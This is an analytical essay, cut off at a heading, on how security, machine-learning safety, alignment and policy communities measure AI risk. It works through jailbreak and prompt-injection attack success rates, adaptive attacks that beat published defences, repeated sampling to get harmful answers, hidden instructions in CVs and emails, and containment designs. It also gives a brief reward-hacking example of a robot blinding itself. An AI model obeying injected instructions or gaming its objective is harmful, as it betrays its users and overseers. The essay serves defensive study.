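# How Definitions of Success Shape Disagreements About AI Risk

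## Four communities and their measures of success

AI risk researchers study how artificial intelligence might cause harm and what would make that harm less likely or less severe. These harms range from bad medical advice given by a chatbot to fraud, model theft and human extinction. Several professional communities work on them, and they often reach opposite verdicts on the same system. One may call a new model safer because it refuses more dangerous requests than the last one did, while another calls it broken because someone got past the refusals within a day. Both may have their facts right but use different measures of success. A community's measure of success is the quantity it wants to see improve before it will say that risk has fallen. It is unclear how much of the disagreement these different measures explain, because studies of expert disagreement also find differences in forecasts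 and in beliefs about cause and effect.

Four communities do much of this work: security, machine-learning safety, alignment and policy. The division is rough. Katie McQue's guide for the US broadcaster NPR, *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing voices rather than two camps, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces a separate field of AI ethics, which gained momentum when systems in use began to do visible harm. People also work across these communities. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) sets out a security agenda, but its twelve authors include staff of the network-security company Palo Alto Networks, the think tank RAND and Redwood Research, which is better known for work on AI systems that might turn against their developers.

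### Where each community came from

Security people come from computer security and have kept its habits. Their threat model (a statement of who or what might cause harm, with what abilities and by what route) includes an adversary from the start. They protect the system itself, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), the data behind it and the conversations its users expect to be private. The textbook goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability, which mean that outsiders cannot read what they should not, tamper with the system or knock it out of service. The obvious measure is the prevention rate, the share of attacks that the defence stops, but security researchers trust this figure only after an adaptive evaluation, a test in which the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it.

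This community counts more than prevention as success. Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should do. The ten items with the highest scores for importance include deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI, tamper-resistant hardware for weights, and fine-grained permissions for AI agents (models that take actions, such as sending email, with little supervision). Plans for responding to incidents come third on a separate list of the best value for money. So this one community would call it success if an attack failed, if it got through but achieved little, or if the victim quickly repaired the damage. The ranking deserves some caution because three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and they disclose that their recommendations could enlarge its market.

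Machine-learning safety developed among the people who build and train models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with setting the early technical agenda. That paper dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Researchers in this field want to protect the people around a system from its mistakes, and they usually report success as a falling rate of bad outputs on a set of test cases. Policymakers now read such figures too. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote for them, lists among its highlights that one common attack on models succeeds less often than before.

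In the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Francis Rhys Ward contrasts two groups that both use the term "AI safety". Safety engineers set requirements for a system, such as a self-driving car, and gather evidence from testing and verification that the system meets them. The other group worries about machines smarter than people, and much of its classic work applies decision theory and game theory to systems that did not yet exist.

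That second group is the core of the alignment community, which works to make AI systems' aims and conduct match what people intend. A system can follow its designers' instructions exactly without doing what they meant. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, mention a robot that is told to achieve a room free of mess and disables its own vision so that it finds none. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, date the community's concerns to discussions of superintelligence from the mid-2000s. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) records the interest of philanthropies and research centres devoted to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and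 Alignment Research* (2026), found close-knit networks with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources) and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present choices). The ethnography also identified a danger that everyone would come to think alike.

The Alignment Forum, a website where these researchers publish, states that it exists mainly because misaligned AI may be "the greatest risk to our civilization that has ever arisen". Success therefore means a lower chance of existential catastrophe. A security team can count last month's breaches, but alignment researchers cannot observe this chance. They have to estimate it from theory and from experiments on weaker systems, with no track record to check the estimate against in advance. The word "alignment" also has a more modest use, which causes confusion. Qi and colleagues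 count a model's refusal to write disinformation as alignment, but good results on refusals are rather limited evidence of what a far more capable system would do.

The policy community consists of legislators, regulators, standards bodies and their advisers. It borrows from older industries; Qi and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, advises AI risk managers to take cues from transportation and healthcare. Policymakers want to protect the public, but few expect to eliminate risk. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) cites the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Under that standard, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and society's current values determine what is tolerable. Success therefore means that residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards are in place, falls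 below a threshold. Regulators may also ask about added risk, the risk a system creates beyond what existing tools allow.

### Safety and security

A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, which the model obeys against its user's wishes, so the user is normally the victim rather than the attacker. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking, and official glossaries disagree about borderline cases. NIST (2025) treats a jailbreak as an attack through prompts and extends "prompt injection" to some attacks by the user. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques, includes tampering with a model's weights as a way to jailbreak it. Because definitions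 differ, two counts of jailbreaks may not measure the same thing.

To decide which field both attacks belong to, Qi and colleagues use a distinction from older industries. Safety concerns harm that a system does to the world around it, while security concerns harm that someone else does to the system. A self-driving car hitting a pedestrian is a safety failure, whereas an attacker poisoning a model's training data is a security failure, even if nobody is harmed as a result. Safety work has therefore dealt mostly with accidents and security work with adversaries, but the two overlap because an attacker who takes over a system may then cause the harm that safety researchers fear.

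The mathematics differs too. Accidents follow a fairly stable pattern, so a developer can collect many examples x from ordinary use and choose the model settings θ that make the average loss L as small as possible:

min over θ of the average of L(θ, x)

An adversary, by contrast, chooses the input. The defender has to keep down the largest loss that any available attack a can bring about:

min over θ of [ max over a of L(θ, a) ]

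A fault that occurs once in a million ordinary uses has almost no effect on the first expression, but it can entirely determine the second, because an attacker who knows of the fault can trigger it every time.

The two fields therefore ask for different evidence. In security, one successful adaptive attack is often enough to discredit a defence, whereas in safety a measure that halves failures is considered good. Qi and colleagues think critics are wrong to judge safety measures by the security standard. Refusal training reduces accidental harm, even though jailbreaks get round it easily. Their paper cites earlier work on image classifiers, in which a defence that attackers had already beaten still helped against ordinary image corruption. This argument seems right, but it helps only if the people who publish a safety figure also state that no attacker took part in the test.

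Qi and colleagues counted 299 matches for "safety" in one 2023 report on a large language model and five for "security", none of which dealt with attacks on AI. A word count is weak evidence, but their other examples are stronger. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk framework for the safety of medical devices, but in 2014 it still had to issue guidance to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity. In nuclear diplomacy, American negotiators separated safety from security, while Chinese and Russian each have a single word (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*) that covers both. Negotiators could easily interpret a proposal for an agreement on "AI safety" differently.

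Lin and colleagues instead separate safety from security by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate harm. They give the example of protecting a message. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, detects corruption by noise on the line, but a forger can alter the text and compute a new checksum. A message authentication code also detects the forger's changes because it depends on a secret key. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, draws much the same line between safety and security as Qi and colleagues do but excludes alignment from safety. She argues that a system that does what its makers intend has met a requirement, but what they intend may itself hurt other people. For example, a self-driving car may be required to reach the correct lane before a turn, while the safety requirement is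 that it should not force other drivers to brake or swerve hard.

Singhal distinguishes safety from security by who sets the standard. Society decides what risk is tolerable, while a system's owner writes the security policy. On that view, much of what AI developers publish as safety frameworks is really security. (The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.) Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the widest definition, which counts as AI safety any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, including bias and loss of privacy. They object to reserving the name for work on future catastrophes or for the methods of safety engineering. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a related complaint, that the core of the *International AI Safety Report* focuses too narrowly on technical fixes.

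Suppose a swindler jailbreaks a chatbot and has it write letters that cheat pensioners. Lin and colleagues would call this a security matter because the harm was intended. Qi and colleagues would call the broken guardrail a security failure and the pensioners' loss a safety failure. The main *International AI Safety Report*, which Lin and colleagues give as an example of broad usage, puts malicious use under safety. Incident registers based on these three definitions would show different totals for the same year, even if each counted correctly.

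### An email agent and three defences

An invented example makes the point with numbers. A firm lets an AI agent read and answer its email. Over a year the agent receives N = 1,000 hostile messages, each with a prompt injection inside, and each succeeds with probability p = 0.01. A successful message does damage at a rate of r = $200 an hour until the firm has detected, contained and repaired the breach, which takes T = 48 hours. There may also be a cap C on the damage from any one breach, for example a spending limit on the agent's account. The expected loss is

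N · p · min(C, r · T)

At first there is no cap, so each breach costs 200 × 48 = $9,600. The firm should expect ten breaches, for an expected loss of $96,000. It can afford one of three improvements. A better filter would cut p to 0.001, a spending limit would set C at $500, and better monitoring and backups would cut T to two hours.

| Defence | Prevention rate | Loss per breach | Expected loss | Chance of at least one breach |
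|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 99% | $9,600 | $96,000 | over 99.99% |
| Better filter | 99.9% | $9,600 | $9,600 | 63% |
| $500 cap | 99% | $500 | $5,000 | over 99.99% |
| Two-hour recovery | 99% | $400 | $4,000 | over 99.99% |

The filter has the best prevention rate, and the other two defences leave the firm's original rate unchanged. But the filter also has the highest expected loss, more than twice that of fast recovery. Fast recovery has the lowest, though the cap does better if repair takes longer than two and a half hours or damage exceeds $250 an hour. Someone who wants a guarantee might choose the cap even at a slightly higher expected loss, because it holds however long repair takes. Under the formula, the filter's benefit multiplies with that of either other defence, but the cap adds nothing to a two-hour recovery, which already limits the loss per breach to $400.

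Now suppose a single message can get the agent to send out the trade secret the business depends on. Neither a spending limit nor a quick clean-up would help, because the breach is unrecoverable. The only measure that matters is then the chance of getting through the year without a breach, not dollars per hour. If messages succeed or fail independently, that chance is (1 − p)^N. At the original p, it is about 0.004%. The filter raises it to 37%, which makes the filter the best option again but still leaves a 63% chance of ruin. To bring the chance of ruin down to 1%, the firm would need a p of about one in 100,000.

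The calculation assumes a fixed p, which is the average-case view. An attacker who finds a wording that gets through will send it again, and for those messages p is close to 1 whichever filter the firm bought. A cap or a fast recovery would still limit the ordinary damage.

The four communities would probably focus on different columns. A machine-learning researcher with a test set would look at the prevention rate. An alignment researcher would look at the last column, because they are concerned about the unrecoverable case. Security engineers may well disagree among themselves. A regulator might ask whether a loss of $4,000 a year is tolerable, and how much of it the firm would have lost anyway with a human clerk.

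### A test for disputes about measures

Suppose two of the firm's advisers disagree before anyone has thought of the unrecoverable case. One says the filter is the best of the three defences and the other says it is the worst. They agree once both state their claims in expected dollars, or once both state them as prevention rates. This suggests that a dispute is about the measure if it disappears when both sides state their claims in the same quantity. If it remains, the sides disagree about something else, perhaps about whether the filter reduces p to 0.001.

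The idea comes from philosophical work on verbal disputes. David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* (2011) starts with a story by William James in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel keeps to the far side of the trunk, always facing him. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "go round" means. He does if it means passing north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but not if it means passing its front, sides and back. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about. For harder cases, Chalmers proposes a method of elimination, in which the parties stop using the disputed word and look for any part of their original disagreement that they can still state without it. They can also split the word in two. For the email agent, "safe" might become safe₁, "stops at least 99.9% of attacks", and safe₂, "never loses more than $500 to one attack", and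 the advisers can then see whether they disagree about either.

Real disputes are rarely so simple. Qi and colleagues describe one in which critics said it hardly mattered that a jailbreak could get a chatbot to explain how to build a bomb, because the instructions were naive and impractical. The security response was that the attack broke a guardrail, which is a property of the system worth protecting. If the first claim were stated in expected injuries and the second as an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal), each side could accept the other's figure. But Qi and colleagues defend research on broken guardrails partly because they expect the same break to be far more dangerous in more powerful models. A critic might not share that forecast, and Chalmers calls disputes of this kind partly verbal.

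The June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 also mixes a disagreement about definitions with one about facts. After a jailbreak, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to disable both models for every customer. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said nobody had found a "universal" one against Mythos. Whether a universal jailbreak exists and whether any jailbreak exists are separate questions, and the two sides could agree on the answers to both. A security expert whom Willison (2026) quoted the next day denied that there had been a bypass at all, since the prompts asked the model to fix bugs and test the patches, as defenders do every day. How much that ability also helps attackers is a factual question that agreeing on a definition of "jailbreak" would not settle.

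A dispute about the measure may still be worth having. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, observes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would seem to be to declare it over. That would be premature for measures of success. The two advisers can agree on every number in the table and, with one budget to spend, still have to settle which loss the firm should care about most. Chalmers himself allows that words matter when a law or a contract depends on them, and a statute that uses the word "safe" depends on what it means.

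The test also needs a quantity that both sides can use, and sometimes there is none. For example, there is no accepted way to convert a fall in the attack success rate into a fall in the probability of human extinction. Without a conversion, the test is inconclusive, and the fact that the two sides use different measures does not show that the measures cause their dispute.

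## Prevention rates and what they leave out

The firm with the email agent knew in advance that one hostile message in a hundred would succeed. A real developer has to estimate that rate by attacking its own system and counting the successes. The estimate depends heavily on how the developer sets up the test, so one defence can have several correct attack success rates.

### How testers produce an attack success rate

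Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, take the number apart, using jailbreaks as their example. Testers begin with a set of harmful requests, such as a request for help in making a phishing website. They alter each request with some jailbreak method, send it to the model and pass the answer to a judge, which marks it 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The judge may be a person, a search for certain words or another language model. The testers then combine the marks into a percentage, and there is more than one way to do that. Suppose there are n harmful requests and K tries at each, and J(i, k) is the judge's mark for try k at request i. Two common versions are

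one-try rate = (1/n) · Σ J(i, 1)

best-of-K rate = (1/n) · Σ max over k of J(i, k)

Both rates use the number of requests as the denominator, although the name suggests the number of attacks. The second rate counts one success in 392 tries the same as 392 successes.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first method, the researchers drew 392 answers to each request and had a judge score the most promising one, while for the second they drew only one answer. If any one answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one of 392 independent answers is harmful is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. The gap between the methods may therefore come largely from the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues put harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness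 of its answers turned up, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, the best reached 88% and many stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough because the judges were not identical, but it suggests that repeated sampling alone can work nearly as well as the best of those jailbreaks and better than many of them.

Test requests don't always ask for something prohibited. The same earlier study used 160 requests meant to break AI companies' usage policies, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. The study reported success rates above 80% for political requests to two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests and found that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two broke no rule.

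Judges make mistakes too, and the mistakes need not cancel out. Let α be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as successes. On average, the test will show

measured rate = t · α + f · (1 − α)

Suppose two models each give harmful answers 50% of the time, and a judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. If the judge flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its safe ones, that model's measured rate is 60%. If it flags 76% of the second model's harmful answers and 16% of its safe ones, the measured rate is 46%. The second model looks a good deal safer only because the judge makes different errors on its answers. One research team found a similar problem in practice when it noticed that its judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply by the model Claude 2.1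 for a harmful one.

A developer can still learn something by comparing the prevention rates of two versions of a model if the requests, the number of tries and the judge stay the same, but the comparison does not measure how either version would fare against someone who has studied its defences.

### Twelve defences under adaptive evaluation

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., October 2025) provides the best evidence so far on how much a defence's measured success depends on the attacker. Fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of these defences add instructions to the model's prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and others use a separate filter model or a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Most of the defences' designers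 had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had generally tested against a fixed list of old attacks or general-purpose attack programs with modest computing budgets.

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences using attackers that adapted to each one. Some attackers were automated and revised their attempts based on earlier failures, and more than 500 people also took part in an online competition. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences. For one, it rose from a reported 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%, and for two others it rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. The most resistant of the four filters still let the attacker through 71% of the time. On a subset of cases attempted by both people and an automated search, the search succeeded in 69%, while the people together succeeded in all of them.

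A fixed list of attacks mostly tests whether a defence can handle attacks its designers could already have seen, and some designers had trained their defences on such attacks. The failure rate also depends on what the attacker knows. One of the hidden checks failed 76% of the time against an attacker who didn't know about it and 95% of the time against one who had read the paper describing it.

These rates do not rank the defences, since Nasr and colleagues tested them on different benchmarks. The researchers checked the successes by hand because automated judges can be fooled, so one of the worries above does not apply. A more important limit is that they deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. A rate of 96% therefore means that a determined expert will probably get in, but a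 firm also needs to know how many of its attackers are determined experts. A better result would not have proved a defence sound either, since in the researchers' view the most an evaluation can do is try hard to break a defence and fail.

### One try and two hundred

Developers have since begun to publish more informative figures in system cards, the documents in which they report tests of a new model. VentureBeat reported that for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic broke down the success of prompt injections by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. A few months later, Fernando Irarrázaval publicly challenged people to email an assistant running on the same model and make it leak a secret. According to Willison (2026), 2,000 people made about 6,000 attempts and none succeeded.

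| Test of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attempts | Added protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | None | 0% |
| Graphical computer use | 1 | None | 17.8% |
| Graphical computer use | Up to 200 | None | 78.6% |
| Graphical computer use | Up to 200 | Safeguards on | 57.1% |
| Public email challenge | About 6,000 | Written rules in the prompt | 0% |

A prevention rate describes a model in a particular setting with a particular attacker, and it can change greatly if the setting or the attacker changes. Someone who saw only the first or last row would think the problem was solved, while someone who saw only the third would think the model was too unsafe to be given access to a computer.

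The second and third rows also show that tries are not independent. If each try had a separate 17.8% chance of success, eight tries would have been enough to reach 79%, and 200 would have made a breach almost certain. But more than a fifth of the attacks had still failed after 200 tries. The likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to breach and others resist repeated tries. Suppose that 20 scenarios in 100 are always breached and the other 80 never are. The success rate is then 20% after one try and still 20% after 200. If instead each of the 100 has a 20% chance of being breached on every try, the one-try rate is the same, but practically all are breached after 200 tries. If p is the chance of a breach on each try, the chance of a breach within K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This is a concave function of p, so for a given average p, any spread between scenarios lowers the success rate after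 many tries.

Adaptive attackers have the opposite effect, because they learn from each failure and their later attempts may be better than their first. Readers therefore cannot calculate either figure from the other, and a developer has to report both.

A report of a prevention rate also has to give the denominator. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy that reviewed the 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, cites a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive injections in coding, down from 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is a share of scenarios, more than 99% of them held through all 200 attempts, which is impressive. If it is a share of attempts, there were on average 0.82 successes per scenario, which could all have fallen in 0.41% of the scenarios or been spread one each across 82% of them.

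The same card led to a disagreement about whether the new model was better or worse than its predecessors. Anthropic said in its summary that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection by the testing company Gray Swan. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that Anthropic had disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both can be true because the results differ between settings. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again led with a best result on an external injection benchmark.

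A rate of zero also needs careful interpretation. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode", in which a second model decides whether to allow each action, the default for most users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had commissioned, made 720 injection attempts based on 72 scenarios, and none succeeded against three current models. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If attempts at the same scenario always succeed or fail together, there are only 72 independent observations and the limit is about 4%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a different attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time, as Willison recounts. A reader then pointed out that this was not strictly a prompt injection,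 because the model never obeyed a hidden instruction, and Willison agreed. A register of prompt injections could therefore omit the attack, even though it would have run the attacker's code on the user's machine.

### Whether 99% is a failing grade

Willison objected to such percentages before most of these figures existed. In June 2025, he complained in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that guardrail vendors boast of catching "95% of attacks", which he considered very much a failing grade in web security. By September he was calling 99% a failing grade too, because if 1% of attacks get through, an adversary will find one that does.

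The argument is strongest when tries are cheap and failure has no consequences for the attacker. If tries were independent, raising the prevention rate from 99% to 99.9% would raise the expected number of tries from 100 to 1,000. At one cent a try, the attacker's expected bill would rise from $1 to $10, which would deter nobody. But if every failure risks a closed account or an alert to the victim, a thousand failures are a serious obstacle. Defenders of prevention rates have such risks in mind when they reply that lowering attackers' success rates makes attacks harder. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but claims that the company's filters make successful jailbreaks expensive and laborious to produce.

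There is some evidence on how much effort a jailbreak takes. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on one of Anthropic's defences without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different requests. They did find narrower ones. In February the UK's AI Security Institute developed a stronger method of attack, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. So guardrails do make attackers work harder, but a single new idea can sharply reduce the effort required. Once somebody publishes a working jailbreak, the next attacker has almost no work to do. Hours of expert work may be a better measure of a guardrail than a percentage, though that depends on the experts and their methods.

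The other reply concerns ordinary use, where nobody is searching for the 1%. Anthropic also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one of the agent's requests for permission with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands. That is a very poor score by Willison's standard, but compared with the testers' decisions, auto mode would cut the share of dangerous commands that go through from 86.4% to 11%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters have some practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attackers.

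Willison seems right about systems where one successful attack does irreversible damage, and his critics seem right about harms that add up over many small failures. His advice after the 6,000 failed emails fits this distinction. The result surprised him, and he thought training had made injections much harder, but he still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible harm. For coding agents, he wants a sandbox, which limits what the agent can reach even if an attack succeeds.

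Both sides also have to consider the effect on legitimate users, which a prevention rate doesn't measure. A filter that refuses every request has a prevention rate of 100%. Nasr and colleagues note that the filters in their study could have flagged many of the successful attacks, but only by also flagging many more innocent inputs. Anyone comparing two filters therefore needs both the prevention rate and the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a filter blocks.

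### The dispute over whether jailbreaks matter

The critics who dismissed a chatbot's naive bomb instructions judged the case by harm, while the security researchers who answered them judged it by whether the guardrail had held. The two measures conflicted again in the June 2026 dispute over Fable 5, this time with more evidence on harm.

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same work to weaker models. Several, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Anthropic also said it sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In its view, the Amazon jailbreak only unlocked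 requests within this safety margin.

The government's side is less well documented. While Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS reported that officials attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner", but Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence". The jailbreak's severity remained in dispute.

Different measures explain part of the dispute between Anthropic and the government, but probably the smaller part. The two sides mostly agree once the question is whether the guardrail failed, because Anthropic conceded that its filters had let through something they were set to block. They still disagree about harm, because they differ over whether an attacker gained anything that a weaker model would not have supplied. Comparing the model's answers with those of weaker models is the right way to investigate that factual question, though here the company with the most to lose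 from a bad result ran the comparison. The two sides could also disagree about how much unconfirmed danger justifies shutting down a widely used product.

The repair did not settle the dispute either. The government lifted its order on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. This prevention rate addresses the complaint that the guardrail had failed, but it covers only one attack that the defenders already knew about and does not estimate how well the filter will block the next technique. Anthropic says the new filter also flags harmless coding requests more often.

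Anthropic has answered other jailbreak reports in terms of harm. When a researcher publicly claimed to have broken Fable 5, the company said that some of the outputs had not come from the model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, according to SecurityWeek. If that is correct, the harm was negligible, but it is still unclear whether the guardrail should have stopped those answers.

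Anthropic has since proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity that would combine the two measures. Its four criteria are how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The CNAS proposal is similar but adds depth, meaning whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, for a conversation or for long tasks by an agent. On Anthropic's scale, the first criterion can override the others. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops and it is classed as informational, however broad it is. Defining severity this way settles the old dispute in the critics' favour. A security researcher could reasonably object that a broad jailbreak with no harmful use today still exposes a weakness that the next model may share.

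That objection grows stronger as models become more capable. When chatbots knew little that a search engine could not supply, breaking a guardrail gave users little they couldn't already find, and the critics had a good case. But Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and Anthropic stated in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it can offer Fable to everyone because of Fable's safeguards. If those safeguards failed completely, the public would have roughly what Anthropic now reserves for vetted organisations. Qi and colleagues predicted that the same kind of break would become more dangerous in stronger models, and their forecast looks much better supported than it did in 2024.

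More capable models also make the usual attack success rate less informative, because it typically counts answers to single questions. In a 2025 report on its safeguards against weapons misuse, Anthropic expected that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and was most concerned about universal jailbreaks. Suppose a weapon requires 30 answers and a narrow jailbreak has an independent 50% chance of getting each one. Without retries, the chance of getting all 30 is about one in a billion. But a universal jailbreak that works for the first question will probably work for the other 29. Retries narrow the difference, but two models with the same success rate on single questions could still pose very different risks.

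The harm from a jailbreak can also fall over time, even if the guardrail is not fixed. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have ranked as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

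## Bounded damage as the goal of security design

The sandbox that Willison wants for coding agents limits the harm an attack can do. It does not raise the prevention rate, because an attack is as likely to succeed inside a sandbox as outside. Security engineers call this approach "assume breach": they assume that some attack will get through and design the system to contain it. They measure success by bounded damage, a limit set by design on the harm that one failure can cause, such as the email agent's $500 cap.

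### Limiting what an attack can reach

The simplest technique is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access its task requires. An agent that cannot send anything outside the firm cannot leak a document, even if an attacker has hidden instructions in that document. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) therefore treats the damage from prompt injection as depending mainly on what the agent is permitted to do, and only partly on how well its model resists the attack.

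Separation of duties splits a risky job so that nobody can do all of it alone. For example, one clerk enters a payment and another approves it. With AI agents, one model can read strangers' emails while another decides what to do.

Engineers also put fixed checks outside the model, in ordinary software. An injection may override a prompt that tells an agent to ask before deleting files. A separate program that controls the delete function and requires approval does not process the injected text. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent that forwards an invoice to a manager. Trusted software keeps the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. When the agent proposes to send the invoice, a policy program checks the whole request, and another program sends it only if the request still matches the approval. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after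 approval, the second program does not send the invoice.

Checking actions one at a time can miss harmful combinations. An agent may have permission to read confidential files and permission to email outsiders, and together these let it leak the files. Muruaga's design keeps a record of what the agent has already done and blocks forbidden combinations. It also narrows permissions whenever one agent delegates to another. Let R be the resources an agent may use, A the actions it may take, D the classes of data it may see and X the forbidden combinations. If the delegating agent has scope 1 and the helper's role has scope 2, the helper gets

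(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

When an agent calls a helper, it can pass on only permissions it already has, and the helper must follow all of the agent's prohibitions plus any new ones. The helper also inherits only what remains of the agent's limit on damage. A compromised helper can therefore never reach more than the agent that called it.

### The NCSC's argument

In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made the case for this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by its technical director for platforms research, David C. The article starts with SQL injection, an older attack that many security professionals use as their model for prompt injection.

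Suppose a website pastes whatever a visitor types into a search box straight into a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. A visitor who types a piece of SQL can add a command of their own, and perhaps copy or change the entire database. Parameterised queries fully prevent this attack. The programmer writes the command in advance and leaves a gap for the visitor's text. The database engine treats anything in the gap as data, never as a command, so trying cleverer wordings doesn't help an attacker.

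A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. That sequence contains both the developer's instructions and the stranger's text, and the mechanism handles them the same way. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where an applicant hides a sentence telling the model to approve the application. Developers can train a model to prioritize their own instructions, or mark the CV as data. In his view, these methods make an injection less likely but can't rule it out, because the underlying technology makes no such distinction.

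He therefore prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy" because nobody can fix its confusion about whose instructions it is following. Designers should then expect some injections to succeed and assume that, at worst, an attacker will have direct access to every tool the model can use.

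The advice is therefore for developers to reduce the likelihood of an injection, for instance by marking untrusted text, and to reduce its impact with safeguards that do not depend on the model. They should also log failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to succeed. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange with Willison: while a model processes text from a person, it should have only that person's privileges. A stranger who emails a firm cannot issue refunds, so an agent should not be able to issue them while reading that email.

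David C says only that there may never be a full fix, and his argument does not prove that one is impossible. A model without a built-in boundary between instructions and data might still learn to ignore nearly every injection, as the failed emails to Irarrázaval's assistant suggest. But his conclusion requires only that nobody can guarantee this result, which seems right for current models. The comparison with SQL is also more useful than his title suggests, because the best designs he recommends restore that boundary in the software around the model.

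### How CaMeL works

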